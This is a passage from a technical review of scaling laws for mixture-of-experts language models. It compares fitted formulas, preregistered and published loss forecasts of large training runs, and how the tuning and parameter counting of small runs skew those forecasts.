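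The final losses differed by about 0.01, and the MoE model averaged 45.5 on a set of benchmarks, against 44.0 for the dense model. The team took these results as confirmation of a leverage above 7, because the dense model had 7.2 times as many active parameters and was trained on the same number of tokens.

The result supports the forecast, but only roughly. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, a difference of 0.01 in loss equals the effect of changing the size of such a dense model by about 17%. The measured leverage could therefore be from about 6 to 8.5.

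The figure of 7.2 also compares only parameters and omits the attention computation that grows with passage length. If both models trained on passages of 8,000 tokens, the length they support, the ratio of total computation was about 5 to 6. The team published the prediction together with the result, so it was not preregistered. A single pair of models also cannot show how leverage changes with compute.

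### Laws with more design choices

*Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* fits one formula to 446 runs in which a Tencent team varied five quantities:

L = (eG + f/G + mS² + nS) · (1/N^α + k/Nₐ^α + h·Nₐ/N) + a/N^α + b/D^β + c/Nₐ^α + ε.

The letters have different meanings here. G is the number of active experts, S is the fraction of active experts that are shared, Nₐ is the active parameter count and ε is the irreducible loss. Since eG rises with G and f/G falls, the best number of active experts is √(f/e), or about 7, at any model size. The best fraction of shared experts is also constant, at 31%.

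The term h·Nₐ/N penalises models that use a large share of their parameters. The formula therefore has a best active share, which falls from 43% for a model with 20 billion total parameters to 20% for one with 1 trillion. The largest fitted model had 3.4 billion total parameters, so the 20% figure extrapolates to a model about 300 times larger.

Developers use far smaller shares, with 3% to 4% of parameters active in Kimi K3, Qwen3.8 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The Tencent team recognised that its optimum ignored cost and added a rule that stops increasing the active share when activating another 1% of the parameters would lower the loss by less than a chosen amount. This gave active shares of 5% to 9%, but the result depends on the amount chosen.

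*Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* examines how to divide computation between attention, dense layers and experts when the routing is fixed, with 8 of 288 experts active. It is based on more than 670 models trained with budgets of 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ operations.

Searching all of a model's dimensions at once would be impossible, so the team worked in stages. They first found that the best computation per token grew as C^0.54, where C is the compute budget. At each of six budgets, they then tried 36 combinations of active and total parameters, and adjusted the model's width last. This order works only if width does not change which combination is best. To check this, they tested ten combinations at many widths with a budget of 10¹⁸ operations, using 144 runs. Ranking the combinations at a middle width gave nearly the same order as ranking each at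 its best width, with a correlation of 0.98.

The team also found that the range of nearly optimal designs widens as compute grows. Developers of large models can therefore depart from the recommended design for engineering reasons with little increase in loss.

### The best design on a real cluster

All these laws measure compute in arithmetic operations, but a developer pays for processors and time. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) argue in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* that the best design depends on which measure is used.

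The Amazon team fitted a law to about 150 runs with up to 2.7 billion active parameters, 79 billion total parameters and 8.1 × 10²⁰ operations:

L = a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1 − S)^λ + j/((1 − S)^δ · N^γ · G^η) + e.

This formula adds expert size to the one from Abnar and colleagues. S is now the share of parameters that a token does not use, and G is the width of an ordinary feed-forward network divided by the width of one expert.

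Sarkar and colleagues first fitted the version without G separately for each expert size, holding out the 10% of models with the most active parameters. The errors were only 0.0002 to 0.0037. The paper does not give the extrapolation factor, but it was small. For G = 2, the largest model had only 3.1 times as many active parameters as the smallest. For G = 4 and G = 8, the largest models had 24 layers and the next largest 16, and judging from their dimensions, the factor was probably about two to three.

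The search for the best design used the joint formula, whose held-out error was 0.0078. The data determined only two of the formula's exponents well, those for tokens and expert size. The other constants could change together with little effect on the fit.

For a fixed number of operations, the joint law predicts that the sparsest design within the range of the data is best. But a sparse model uses hardware less efficiently because its experts sit on different processors and tokens have to travel between them. Small experts also give each processor less work at a time. The team estimated from hardware measurements that, on 512 processors, the sparsest design they compared takes 1.70 times as long per operation as the least sparse, and the smallest experts take 2.66 times as long as the largest.

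In one example, the developer has 32 processors for five days, which is too little time for the law's sparsest design to complete its planned 3.3 × 10²¹ operations. In those five days, a less sparse model can train on enough extra tokens to reach a predicted loss 0.031 lower than the sparsest design's. Across clusters of 128 to 1,024 processors and periods of 10 to 40 days, the best sparsity stayed between about 91.5% and 96.3%, with no clear trend.

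These recommendations are large extrapolations. The best design for 256 processors and 20 days would use 1.23 × 10²³ operations, about 150 times as many as the largest run used in the fit.

The team also trained four of the designs, with up to 250 billion total parameters, using 15 to 20 times as much compute as the largest run in the fit. They used these runs to test the ranking of the designs and did not report errors in predicted loss. The table shows the two designs with the lowest predicted losses.

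| | Larger experts | Smaller experts |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 250 billion | 126 billion |
| Active parameters | 8.5 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Sparsity | 96.6% | 95.6% |
| Predicted hardware efficiency, relative to the best of the four | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Measured hardware efficiency, relative to the best of the four | 0.84 | 0.69 |

At equal numbers of operations, the model with smaller experts had the lower loss for much of training, until the two models' losses became equal near 10²² operations. When the comparison was adjusted for hardware efficiency, the model with larger experts overtook the other much earlier.

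This supports the argument about expert size but provides little evidence about sparsity, since the model that gained from the adjustment was slightly sparser than the other. The efficiency forecasts ranked the four designs correctly but overstated the penalty for these two. If they overstate it for sparse designs in general, the best sparsity on a real cluster is higher than the team calculated.

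### Flat optima

The best sparsity, like the best model size, is hard to determine precisely because loss is nearly flat around it. The table shows how large this problem can be by applying Abnar and colleagues' fitted law to models with 10 billion total parameters and a budget of 10²¹ operations. The last column gives the extra compute each design would need to match the best one.

| Share of experts active | Number of experts if 8 are active | Predicted loss | Extra compute needed |
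|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 400 | 2.124 | 112% |
| 3% | 267 | 2.108 | 25% |
| 5.8% | 138 | 2.097 | none |
| 10% | 80 | 2.105 | 11% |
| 15% | 53 | 2.122 | 32% |

All five losses are within 1.3% of each other, although the number of experts varies more than sevenfold. The law's typical error on the runs used to fit it was 0.024, about the same as the difference in loss between the best design and the first or last design in the table.

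The best sparsity may be known more accurately than this suggests, because errors that affect neighbouring designs equally would cancel when those designs are compared. But the errors were three times larger on the models with 98% sparsity than on the less sparse ones, so they do not all cancel.

Missing the best percentage of experts to use by a moderate amount wastes little compute. Using 10% of the experts instead of 5.8% wastes about a tenth of the compute, but using 2% would more than double the compute needed.

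Some design choices affect the predicted loss much less. In *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts*, changing the share of shared experts from 13% to 31% alters the predicted loss by less than 0.001. The law's average error is about 0.006, so its exact optimum of 31% has little practical meaning.

### Whether more sparsity always helps

The laws seem to disagree about whether a best sparsity exists, but mostly they answer different questions.

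| What stays fixed | Best design | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | The sparsest within the data | Abnar and colleagues; Sarkar and colleagues |
| Compute and computation per token | The sparsest tested, with 0.8% of experts active | Tian and colleagues |
| Compute and total parameters | An optimum that gets sparser with total size and less sparse with compute | Abnar and colleagues |
| Total parameters and training tokens | 20% to 43% of parameters active | *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* |
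| Processors and training time | About 4% to 9% of parameters active | Sarkar and colleagues |

The Tencent optimum is the least sparse because the number of training tokens is fixed. A sparser model uses less compute per token, but the saved compute cannot go toward training on more tokens. The Tencent team also kept total size constant by making the experts larger and fewer as the active share grew, so the models with a high active share had few experts to choose from.

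Applying the same constraint to the law of Abnar and colleagues removes much of the disagreement at moderate sizes. For 30 billion total parameters, that law gives a best active share of 45%, close to the Tencent law's 40%. The gap is wider at 671 billion, where the two laws give 10% and 22%, respectively.

At fixed compute, more sparsity always helps within the tested range, but the joint formula of Sarkar and colleagues has an optimum just beyond it. At 10²² operations and G = 4, the predicted loss is 1.549 with 5% of the parameters active and 1.529 with 2%. It reaches a minimum of 1.521 at about 0.7%, then rises as the active share shrinks further. None of the fitted models had less than 1.9% of its parameters active, and the team notes that the predicted rise at extreme sparsity comes from the shape of the formula, not from the data.

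The two versions of this formula even give opposite predictions in the limit of very large models with unlimited data. In that limit, the earlier fit by Abnar and colleagues, in which the exponent λ is negative, gives a model with 95% sparsity a loss 0.18 below that of a dense model. The later fit by Sarkar and colleagues, in which λ is positive, gives it a loss 0.08 above. Both teams found that sparser models did better in their own experiments, so those experiments can't show which prediction is right.

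Sparsity can be defined in more than one way, so a recommendation of "5% active" could mean noticeably different models. Ling-mini-beta, for example, activates 3.1% of its routed experts, 3.4% of its experts when the shared one is included, and 4.9% of its parameters.

Definitions matter more for expert size. Krajewski and colleagues found that smaller experts always lowered the loss if the router's compute was ignored, whereas Tian and colleagues found an optimal size. The two groups define granularity differently, and the same expert has twice the granularity under Krajewski and colleagues' definition. The smallest experts Krajewski and colleagues tested, at a granularity of 16, were a quarter as wide as the model, so their experiments stopped short of Tian and colleagues' optimum of 12, which corresponds to experts about a sixth as wide as the model.

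In the Amazon runs, the benefit levelled off sooner, at expert widths between 0.63 and 0.31 times the model's width. Routing may explain part of this difference, because Tian and colleagues found that larger experts work better when the router spreads tokens unevenly.

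## Forecasts of large training runs compared with their results

Researchers have mostly tested the laws for MoE models on runs only a few times larger than those used to fit them. A developer already planning to train a large model can run a much harder test with almost no extra work by recording the predicted loss before training. Few developers have published such forecasts. Much of the public record comes from the Marin project, which made forecasts for one large dense model and three MoE models.

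### A dense forecast as a yardstick

The Marin team trained Delphi, a family of dense models, to study scaling and published it in May 2026. The team trained models of different sizes at fixed compute budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ operations upward and fitted a scaling law to the smaller runs. It held out the runs at 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ operations. It preregistered a forecast of the final loss for the largest run, a model with 25 billion parameters trained on 600 billion tokens. According to Marin's model card, the forecast was within 0.2% of the result and took 300 times less compute than the run.

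The factor of 300 applies only to compute. The largest budget below the held-out runs was 3 × 10²⁰ operations, and one model trained at that budget had 6.7 billion parameters, so the final model was only 3.7 times as large. But the 6.7-billion-parameter model was trained on just 7 billion tokens, far too few for its size. If parameters and tokens grow in equal proportion, the best model for 10²³ operations has about 18 times as many parameters as the best one for 3 × 10²⁰.

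An error of 0.2% is small even compared with the improvement the team had to predict. Under the corrected Chinchilla law, the loss of a compute-optimal model falls from about 2.42 to 2.03 between those two budgets. An error of 0.2% is about 0.004, or 1% of that drop. By the conversion used for the Chinchilla law, it is equivalent to a difference of about 11% in compute.

Some of this accuracy may be luck. When Clark and colleagues trained small models that differed only in their random seed, the losses varied by up to 0.01, more than the Delphi error. Larger models may vary less. The Delphi team trained its held-out models with several seeds, so one can separate this noise from the scaling law's error.

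The accuracy also depends on the size of the largest runs used in the fit. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, a web page about a later stage of training, lets readers remove the largest of the small runs and refit the curves. The predictions for 10²¹ and 10²² operations get worse when the fit stops at 2 × 10²⁰, and the fit fails at still lower limits. A developer who used Delphi's formula without its range of small runs could not expect the same accuracy.

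### Two MoE models at 10²³ operations

The team's first large MoE forecast was for its 129B-A16B model, which used about as much compute as the largest Delphi run. Liang, one of the project's founders, gives the preregistered loss as 2.252 in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (2026). According to a summary published with the post, the model's actual loss was lower. Hall puts the result within 1% of the forecast, so the final loss was between about 2.23 and 2.25.

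That range allows for anything from a nearly perfect forecast to one five times less accurate than Delphi's. It is also wide in compute, since a loss 1% below 2.252 is equivalent to about 35% more compute under the corrected Chinchilla law, about 30% under the joint law of Ludziejewski and colleagues for eight experts, and about 22% under the law of Kaplan and colleagues, which has no irreducible loss. None of these laws describes training on Marin's own text, but under all of them the model did no better than the forecast recipe would have done with about a third more compute.

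Snowball also finished within 1% of its loss target, according to Dial. Neither run had a loss spike, a sudden jump in loss that can make a model deviate from its predicted curve.

The second result adds more than another data point of the same kind, because the two models divided nearly equal compute very differently:

| | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
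| 129B-A16B | 16 billion | 1 trillion | 63 |
| 535B-A23B | 23 billion | 18 trillion | 780 |
| Snowball | 2 billion | 10 trillion | 5,000 |

A scaling law with a poor token term could predict the first model well but fail on Snowball, which was trained on far more tokens than is compute-optimal. The 535B model's ratio of tokens to active parameters lies between theirs, so its forecast extrapolated to a much larger model and over 20 times as much compute, but not to an untested ratio.

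The two losses themselves are not comparable. Dial explains that Snowball's training text contained more computer code, which is easier to predict, so its training loss was lower for reasons unrelated to the model's quality.

### The 535-billion-parameter forecast

Before training the 535B model, the team built four smaller MoE models, which it calls a scaling ladder. *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, describes the ladder. The smallest model had 1.6 billion total and 61 million active parameters, and the largest had 27.7 billion total and about 1.2 billion active. Together, the four used about 1% of the 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations planned for the final run.

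These figures help explain Open Athena's statement that the forecast used runs "300x smaller." The final model has 19 times as many total and active parameters as the largest model in the ladder. If 300 refers to compute, the largest of those runs used about 9 × 10²¹ operations, enough to train a model with 1.2 billion active parameters on about 1.25 trillion tokens. That would be roughly 1,000 tokens per active parameter, fairly close to the final model's ratio, so it is plausible that 300 refers to compute.

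On the other possible reading, which is less favourable, the final model has about 330 times as many total parameters as the smallest model in the ladder, but an extrapolation factor should be measured from the largest fitted run. On either reading, the factor in compute is at least about 100, because no single run in the ladder can have used more compute than the whole ladder. The forecast therefore extrapolates well beyond tenfold in both parameters and compute.

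The ladder also gave the team an expected loss at each stage of training, according to Huxiu. If the large model's loss departed from the expected values, the team could look for a fault before using the rest of the compute. The team had already found one fault in the small runs. In longer runs, the gradients, which determine how far each step changes the parameters, grew unusually large, and further tests showed that training could fail completely. The team added a penalty on extreme outputs to prevent this.

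In September, a few weeks into the run, Hall wrote that it was "lining up with our predictions." The model finished pretraining on November 5, almost four weeks before the date in Open Athena's announcement. The public forecast is a score on Paloma, a benchmark that measures how well a model predicts text from many sources. Open Athena's announcement refers to a specific predicted score but does not state it. Both the announcement and Hall's note came out long before there was a final score, so neither shows how close the forecast was.

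### Why changes during the run make the forecast hard to score

The forecast was for a particular recipe, which the team then changed. The team updated the training text, lengthened the passages, and replaced the software that sends tokens to experts on other processors. The software change can affect how many tokens the experts skip. Some changes were planned from the start, and others were improvements made along the way. Huxiu reports that the team intended to use about 80% of the tokens for ordinary pretraining and the rest for a later stage with different text.

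Suppose the forecast is a loss of 2.00 and the model finishes at 1.96. The forecast may have been exactly right for the original recipe, in which case the changes to the recipe lowered the loss by 2%. Or the original recipe might have finished at 2.02, in which case the forecast was too low and the changes lowered the loss by 3%. Both cases end at 1.96, so the final loss alone isn't enough to tell which is true.

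Even a modest change in the data could hide a large error in the law. Under the corrected Chinchilla law, a 1% change in loss at 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations corresponds to changing compute by a factor of about 2.3 to 2.7. This law is for compute-optimal dense models, so the figure is only a rough guide for an MoE model trained on this many tokens.

To choose the text for its latest large run, the team sorted the documents into 200 groups by topic and quality (Held, 2026, *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining*). It then ran just over 1,000 small training experiments and fitted a regression that estimates benchmark performance from how often each group appears. Changing the mix therefore alters something the team tuned carefully because it expected the mix to matter.

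Open Athena expected the later changes to improve performance, so its forecast is a "lower bound on performance", which means an upper bound on loss. A bound is easier to satisfy than a prediction of a single value. A final loss either 0.1% or 5% below the predicted value would satisfy it, but a 5% gap would make the forecast much less useful for planning.

A final loss above the prediction would be stronger evidence against the forecast, but not conclusive, because changes to the training text could also raise the Paloma loss, contrary to the assumption behind the bound. Paloma's test text is fixed, so if the team added material such as code or records of software agents at work, the model could get better at the tasks the team cares about and slightly worse at predicting ordinary prose.

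The team could reduce this uncertainty in at least two ways. It could compare the large model with the ladder just before the first change, when both had followed the original recipe. That comparison would miss the end of training, when the learning rate falls and much of the remaining improvement usually appears. Or it could retrain the small models with all the changes and make a new forecast, which would use about another 1% of the final run's compute. The new forecast would not be preregistered, but it would test the law on the recipe the large model actually followed.

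Snowball has the same problem on a smaller scale. Dial's chart of its training shows that the data mix changed and the passages were lengthened from about 8,000 to 65,000 tokens. The forecast error of less than 1% therefore reflects both the accuracy of the scaling law and the effect of these changes.

The table brings the four Marin forecasts together. The compute equivalents use the corrected Chinchilla law, and dashes mark missing figures.

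| Run | Total / active parameters | Extrapolation factor | Predicted loss | Actual loss | Error | Compute equivalent of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi (dense) | 25 billion / 25 billion | 300× compute | – | – | Within 0.2% | Up to 11% |
| 129B-A16B | 129 billion / 16 billion | – | 2.252 | 2.23 to 2.25 | Within 1%, forecast too high | Up to 35% |
| Snowball | 67 billion / 2 billion | – | – | – | Within 1% | – |
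| 535B-A23B | 535 billion / 23 billion | 19× parameters, 100× to 300× compute | – (Paloma score) | – | – | – |

Of the runs compared here, only the dense one has both a stated forecast error and a stated extrapolation factor. Two MoE models have only the error, and one has only the factor. The MoE results are consistent with the view that forecasts for these models can be nearly as accurate as dense ones, but they do not establish how accuracy declines as the extrapolation factor grows.

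### What other developers disclose

Large developers made such forecasts well before Marin. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) showed that the model's final loss on the company's own code was close to a curve fitted to runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI said it made the prediction shortly after training began, but it published the prediction only with the result. Meta used its scaling law mainly to choose the size of Llama 3 405B (2024), a dense model. It fitted the law to compute budgets of up to 10²² operations and extrapolated to 3.8 × 10²⁵, which gave a recommended size of 402 billion parameters.

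In September 2026, Magic, a company that develops coding models, published a curve for its own recipe in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*. It plots bits per byte for four runs of about 10²¹ to 10²⁴ operations, with a dashed line for larger runs that Magic has not yet trained. Bits per byte, unlike loss per token, can be compared between models that split text differently. Magic fitted the curve to the finished runs, so its closeness to them does not measure how accurately it forecasts larger ones.

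The published numbers are enough to fit a power law with an irreducible loss to the first three runs and predict the fourth. The power law has three constants, so three runs determine it exactly. The middle column of predictions assumes that each run used ten times the compute of the one before. The last column assumes that the third run used 1.6 × 10²³ operations and the fourth used ten times that. The figure for the third run is based on Magic's statement that the run matched a leading open model with about half of GPT-3's compute.

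| Test text | Measured loss of the four runs | Prediction for the fourth, equal steps | Prediction for the fourth, adjusted steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | 0.246, 0.222, 0.202, 0.194 | 0.185 | 0.191 |
| Research papers | 0.527, 0.463, 0.407, 0.383 | 0.358 | 0.373 |
| Mathematical reasoning | 0.890, 0.770, 0.647, 0.587 | No valid fit | 0.560 |

With equal steps, the predicted losses for code and papers are too low by 4.5% and 6.5%. For mathematics, the loss fell slightly more in the second step than in the first, so it shows no sign of approaching a limit, and the irreducible loss can't be estimated this way. With adjusted steps, all three predictions are too low, by about 2%, 3% and 5%.

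This is a harsh test, since three points are too few to average out noise and a developer would normally fit many more. The exact compute of each run also matters a great deal. Still, four finished runs can lie on a smooth curve even when a forecast of the last one, extrapolated by only a factor of ten, misses by several percent.

Magic's estimates of how much compute its recipe saves over other models vary widely with the test. To match DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open MoE model, the recipe would need an estimated 48 times less compute on private code, 45 times less on research papers and 127 times less on mathematical reasoning. Among research papers, the factor ranges from 21 for mathematics to 120 for computer science. The same percentage error in loss would likewise correspond to different amounts of compute on different texts.

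In the same comparison, Moonshot's Kimi K2 scores 0.205 on private code. According to Magic, the Kimi K3 report indicates a 2.5-fold gain in compute efficiency over K2, but that figure compares two recipes and is not a forecast of K3's loss. Ant Group came closer to a forecast with Ling-mini-beta, which Tian and colleagues used to check a predicted compute saving, but the prediction and the result appeared together.

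Microsoft uses scaling curves to decide which changes to adopt. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) presents an MoE model with 1 trillion total and 35 billion active parameters, and describes a framework for choosing pretraining methods by how they scale. The team fits a curve, L = f(C), to a ladder of baseline models. For a candidate that reaches loss L′ with compute C′, it then calculates

Efficiency gain = f⁻¹(L′)/C′,

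where f⁻¹(L′) is the compute the baseline would need to reach the same loss. A gain of 1.3 means 30% more compute for the baseline. Measuring the gain at several sizes helps the team reject changes that work only in small models. The method compares recipes, and a correct choice between two recipes does not require an accurate forecast of either one's final loss.

In October, Microsoft AI (2026) published another post on its methods, *Frontier Pre-training at Microsoft AI*. Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2* reports that the company pretrained its newer base model in 38 days on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 processors. That is about ten times the processor-days planned for Marin's 535B run (768 of the same processors for about 80 days). An outsider can use such figures to estimate a run's compute, but not to judge how accurate a forecast was.

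OpenAI has disclosed losses for a longer series of models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyse the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of the company's code. The loss fell by about 0.022 per year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 per year after that. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend would have predicted about a seventh of the later improvement.

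The line relates loss to the date, and OpenAI could change the architecture, the data and the amount of compute between one model and the next. A scaling law predicts how loss will change with more compute if the training recipe stays the same, so this was not a failure of a scaling law. To test one on these models, OpenAI would have to publish the forecast it made for each of them.

The disclosures differ in how much they can show about forecasting:

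| Developer and model | What it published | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Marin, 129B-A16B and 535B-A23B | Predicted loss of a planned run | Preregistered |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | Predicted and final loss | Forecast early in the run, published with the result |
| Meta, Llama 3 405B | Predicted best size | Used before the run, published with the result |
| Ant Group, Ling-mini-beta | Predicted compute saving | Published with the result |
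| Magic | Curve through four runs | Fitted afterwards |
| OpenAI, 13 models since GPT-3.5 | Final losses | No forecasts given |
| Microsoft AI | Method for comparing recipes | No forecast of a final loss involved |

### Which forecasts become public

Developers have little reason to publish a failed forecast. It can reveal a weakness in their methods, and they may never release a disappointing model. Successful forecasts are good publicity. Published forecasts are therefore likely to have a lower average error than all the forecasts that developers make.

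Selective publication could make forecasts look much more accurate than they are. Suppose forecasting errors follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 2%, and developers publish only forecasts that land within 1% of the result. They would publish about 38% of their forecasts, with an average absolute error of 0.5%, compared with 1.6% for all forecasts. Nobody knows what share actually goes unpublished, so readers cannot simply correct for the bias.

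Developers rarely publish even the losses of finished models. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) calls OpenAI's publication of its 13 results "great and rare transparency."

Comparisons between predicted and final losses leave out runs that become unstable and stop, because those runs have no final loss. Magic says that its first attempts to scale up "kept blowing up in a wide variety of ways," but its chart shows only runs of the current recipe. A developer planning a large run needs to know how likely it is to finish, as well as how close its loss will come to the forecast if it does.

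Marin had one such difficulty with its dense 32B model, which mostly reused the recipe of an 8B model. Marin's retrospective reports that most of the recipe transferred well, but the loss became unstable after about 70,000 training steps, and the team had to change the model partway through to rescue the run. Hall recalls that the team had chosen the settings without much testing. The model was only four times the size of its predecessor, a smaller increase than the later forecasts covered.

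Preregistration partly solves this problem, because a team that has published a run's expected loss and made its training record public cannot quietly drop a bad result. Marin's MoE forecasts therefore deserve more weight than a similar number of successful forecasts announced only after the runs.

These forecasts still come from one team, which used related methods and software for all its runs, so their successes are not independent. A less experienced developer could do worse. The team also favoured designs that it expected to behave predictably. Dial writes that any large departure from the two earlier MoE models would have given up their evidence of stability, and so needed a bigger advantage to justify it. The forecasts were therefore tested on recipes chosen partly because they were easy to forecast, and a developer trying a new router or a much sparser model would be taking a greater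 risk.

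## How the small runs are chosen, tuned and fitted

Some forecast errors start in the small runs, before any extrapolation. The best-known case is the disagreement over the best size of a dense model for a given compute budget. For Chinchilla's budget, about 5.9 × 10²³ operations, Kaplan and colleagues' law gives about 800 billion parameters, while Hoffmann and colleagues' three methods give 40 to 70 billion.

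### From 3 trillion parameters to 77 billion

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the older result, then corrected the procedure step by step until they reached the newer one. They trained dense models of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, with budgets of up to 2.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. They found the best size for each budget using a version of Hoffmann and colleagues' fixed-budget method, then extrapolated the trend to Chinchilla's budget.

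| Procedure | Best size grows as | Best size at Chinchilla's budget | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues' procedure | C^0.835 | 3 trillion | 3 to 4 trillion |
| Also count the last layer's compute | C^0.706 | 787 billion | 630 to 916 billion |
| Also shorten the warmup | C^0.602 | 292 billion | 249 to 355 billion |
| Also match the learning-rate decay to each run | C^0.571 | 183 billion | 152 to 240 billion |
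| Tune the optimizer, without the matched decay | C^0.497 | 77 billion | 70 to 86 billion |

The last layer of a language model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer out of their compute count, which understates the compute by 8% for the largest of the 16 models and by 94% for the smallest. The full parameter count grows 174-fold from the smallest model to the largest, but the count without the last layer grows about 2,500-fold. Leaving the layer out therefore makes the best model size seem to grow faster with compute than it really does.

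Warmup is the start of training, when the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) rises to its full value. Kaplan and colleagues used the same warmup of about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. At small budgets, this was at least as long as the best training run, so small models needed extra tokens to get past it. The best token count therefore grew slowly as budgets increased, and most of the additional compute seemed best used for larger models. Porian and colleagues instead set the number of warmup tokens equal to the number of parameters.

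Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the disagreement on the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan and colleagues lowered the learning rate over 131 billion tokens, but no compute-optimal run in the reproduction was longer than 10 billion, so the learning rate barely fell during these runs. Decaying it fully within each run changed the exponent only from 0.602 to 0.571.

Tuning the optimizer made a larger difference. The original procedure used the same batch size for every model, about 524,000 tokens per update, so the smallest compute-optimal models got only a few hundred updates. The team ran 642 trials on models of up to 221 million parameters and fitted rules for the best settings. Under these rules, the batch size grows from about 41,000 tokens for the smallest model to 1.3 million for the largest, while the learning rate falls from 0.013 to 0.0024. With these settings, the best ratio of tokens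 to parameters stayed between 14 and 16 at every budget, whereas it had ranged from 8 to 1,536 in the original procedure.

The five power laws nearly agree within the range of the data. At the largest budget in the experiments, all of them give a best model size of roughly 0.5 to 0.7 billion parameters. At Chinchilla's budget, which is 23,000 times larger, their exponents differ enough that the largest predicted size is almost forty times the smallest.

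How much of the gap each correction explains depends partly on the order in which the corrections are made. When the team tuned the optimizer but kept the original warmup and compute count, the exponent fell from 0.835 to 0.717, close to the 0.73 that Kaplan and colleagues published after adjusting their exponent of 0.88 for batch size.

The team also tuned each model for runs of 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio used for Chinchilla, which could bias the fit toward that ratio. They estimated that ideal tuning for every ratio would change the exponent by less than 0.032, but even a change that small could alter the best model size at Chinchilla's budget by almost 40%.

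### Counting parameters in small models

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced most of the disagreement to the embedding table, which only Hoffmann and colleagues included in their parameter counts. For models shaped like those in the Chinchilla study, Pearce and Song found that the total count is approximately

N_total = N + 47,491 · N^(1/3),

where N is the count without embeddings. When N is 10 million, embeddings make up half of the model. When N is 1 billion, they make up less than 5%.

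Pearce and Song then assumed the Chinchilla law was true and used it to simulate training curves for 20 models, ranging from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion, excluding embeddings. This is about the range Kaplan and colleagues had studied. When Pearce and Song counted only non-embedding parameters, the best model size appeared to grow with compute as C^0.74 using the law's original constants and C^0.78 using the corrected ones. The true exponents in the simulation were 0.46 and 0.51, respectively. In a check with five real models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, the exponent was 0.49 when embeddings were counted and 0.74 when they were not.

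The two explanations are compatible. Porian and colleagues started from the unadjusted exponent, and parameter counting explains only part of it. Pearce and Song set out to explain the published 0.73, which already included an adjustment for batch size. Pearce and Song's real models were also tiny, and Porian and colleagues used about 1,000 times as much compute.

Whether embedding parameters are counted may matter more for MoE models, because their active parameter counts are small. The fine-grained MoE law, for example, leaves embeddings out. The smallest model used to fit it has 3 million active parameters excluding embeddings, and the largest has 85 million. By Pearce and Song's formula, embeddings, if counted, would make up about 70% of the smallest model's active parameters and 20% of the largest's.

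### How poor tuning distorts a loss forecast

Poor settings raise the loss of small models more than that of large ones, so they change the slope of the loss curve as well as its height. In Porian and colleagues' experiments, shortening the warmup and tuning the optimizer each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 at the smallest budgets but barely changed it at the largest. A power law with an irreducible loss fitted to the tuned runs agreed with the loss of a new run with three times as much compute, while the same kind of curve fitted to the untuned runs extrapolated poorly.

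The effect of such an error on the forecast depends on which run it affects. Suppose a forecaster has four runs, each with ten times the compute of the one before, fits a straight line on logarithmic axes and extends it to a hundred times the compute of the largest run. If the smallest run's loss is 1% too high, the forecast is 0.8% too low. The same error in the second run changes the forecast by only 0.1%, while in the largest run it makes the forecast 1.3% too high. If the fitted curve includes an irreducible loss, an undertuned smallest run may instead make the forecast too high, because the extra drop between the first runs can look like a sign that the loss is levelling off.

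Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, measured how much tuning a small run needs. They fitted scaling laws to models of 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested them on a model of 268 million. At each scale they trained models with random combinations of settings and kept the best. With 4 combinations per scale, they could see no scaling law. With 16 they still could not estimate one reliably, and with 64 a law was visible but extrapolated weakly. They got an accurate law only with 256.

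Good settings are rarer for small models. Only 7.9% of combinations of settings brought the 4-million-parameter model within 0.1 bits per character of its best result, compared with 28.1% for a 134-million-parameter model. With four random tries, a developer therefore has about a 28% chance of finding such a combination for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger one. A developer who tries only a few combinations at every size will tend to underestimate how well the small models can perform.

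Selecting the settings separately for each combination of model size and training tokens also cut the forecasts' mean squared error on the test model by 50%, and letting the learning rate decay cut it by 98%. Because this measure squares the errors, a 98% cut means the typical error fell to about one seventh of its previous size.

The second result is consistent with Porian and colleagues, who found that decay was not essential for estimating the best split between parameters and tokens. They also found that decay lowered the loss, and by more at larger budgets, so leaving it out would affect a forecast of loss.

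Lourie and colleagues also compared six ways of counting parameters and got a reasonable law from each. This need not contradict Pearce and Song, because laws based on different counts can all predict loss well and still recommend different splits of compute between model size and training data.

Runs this small can be tuned extensively. If training tokens grow in proportion to parameters, one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million. But extrapolating far beyond the small runs can still be unreliable, even when they are well tuned. When Lourie and colleagues fitted laws to separate samples of 128 runs, the curves agreed near the data but diverged farther away, because their estimates of the irreducible loss varied widely.

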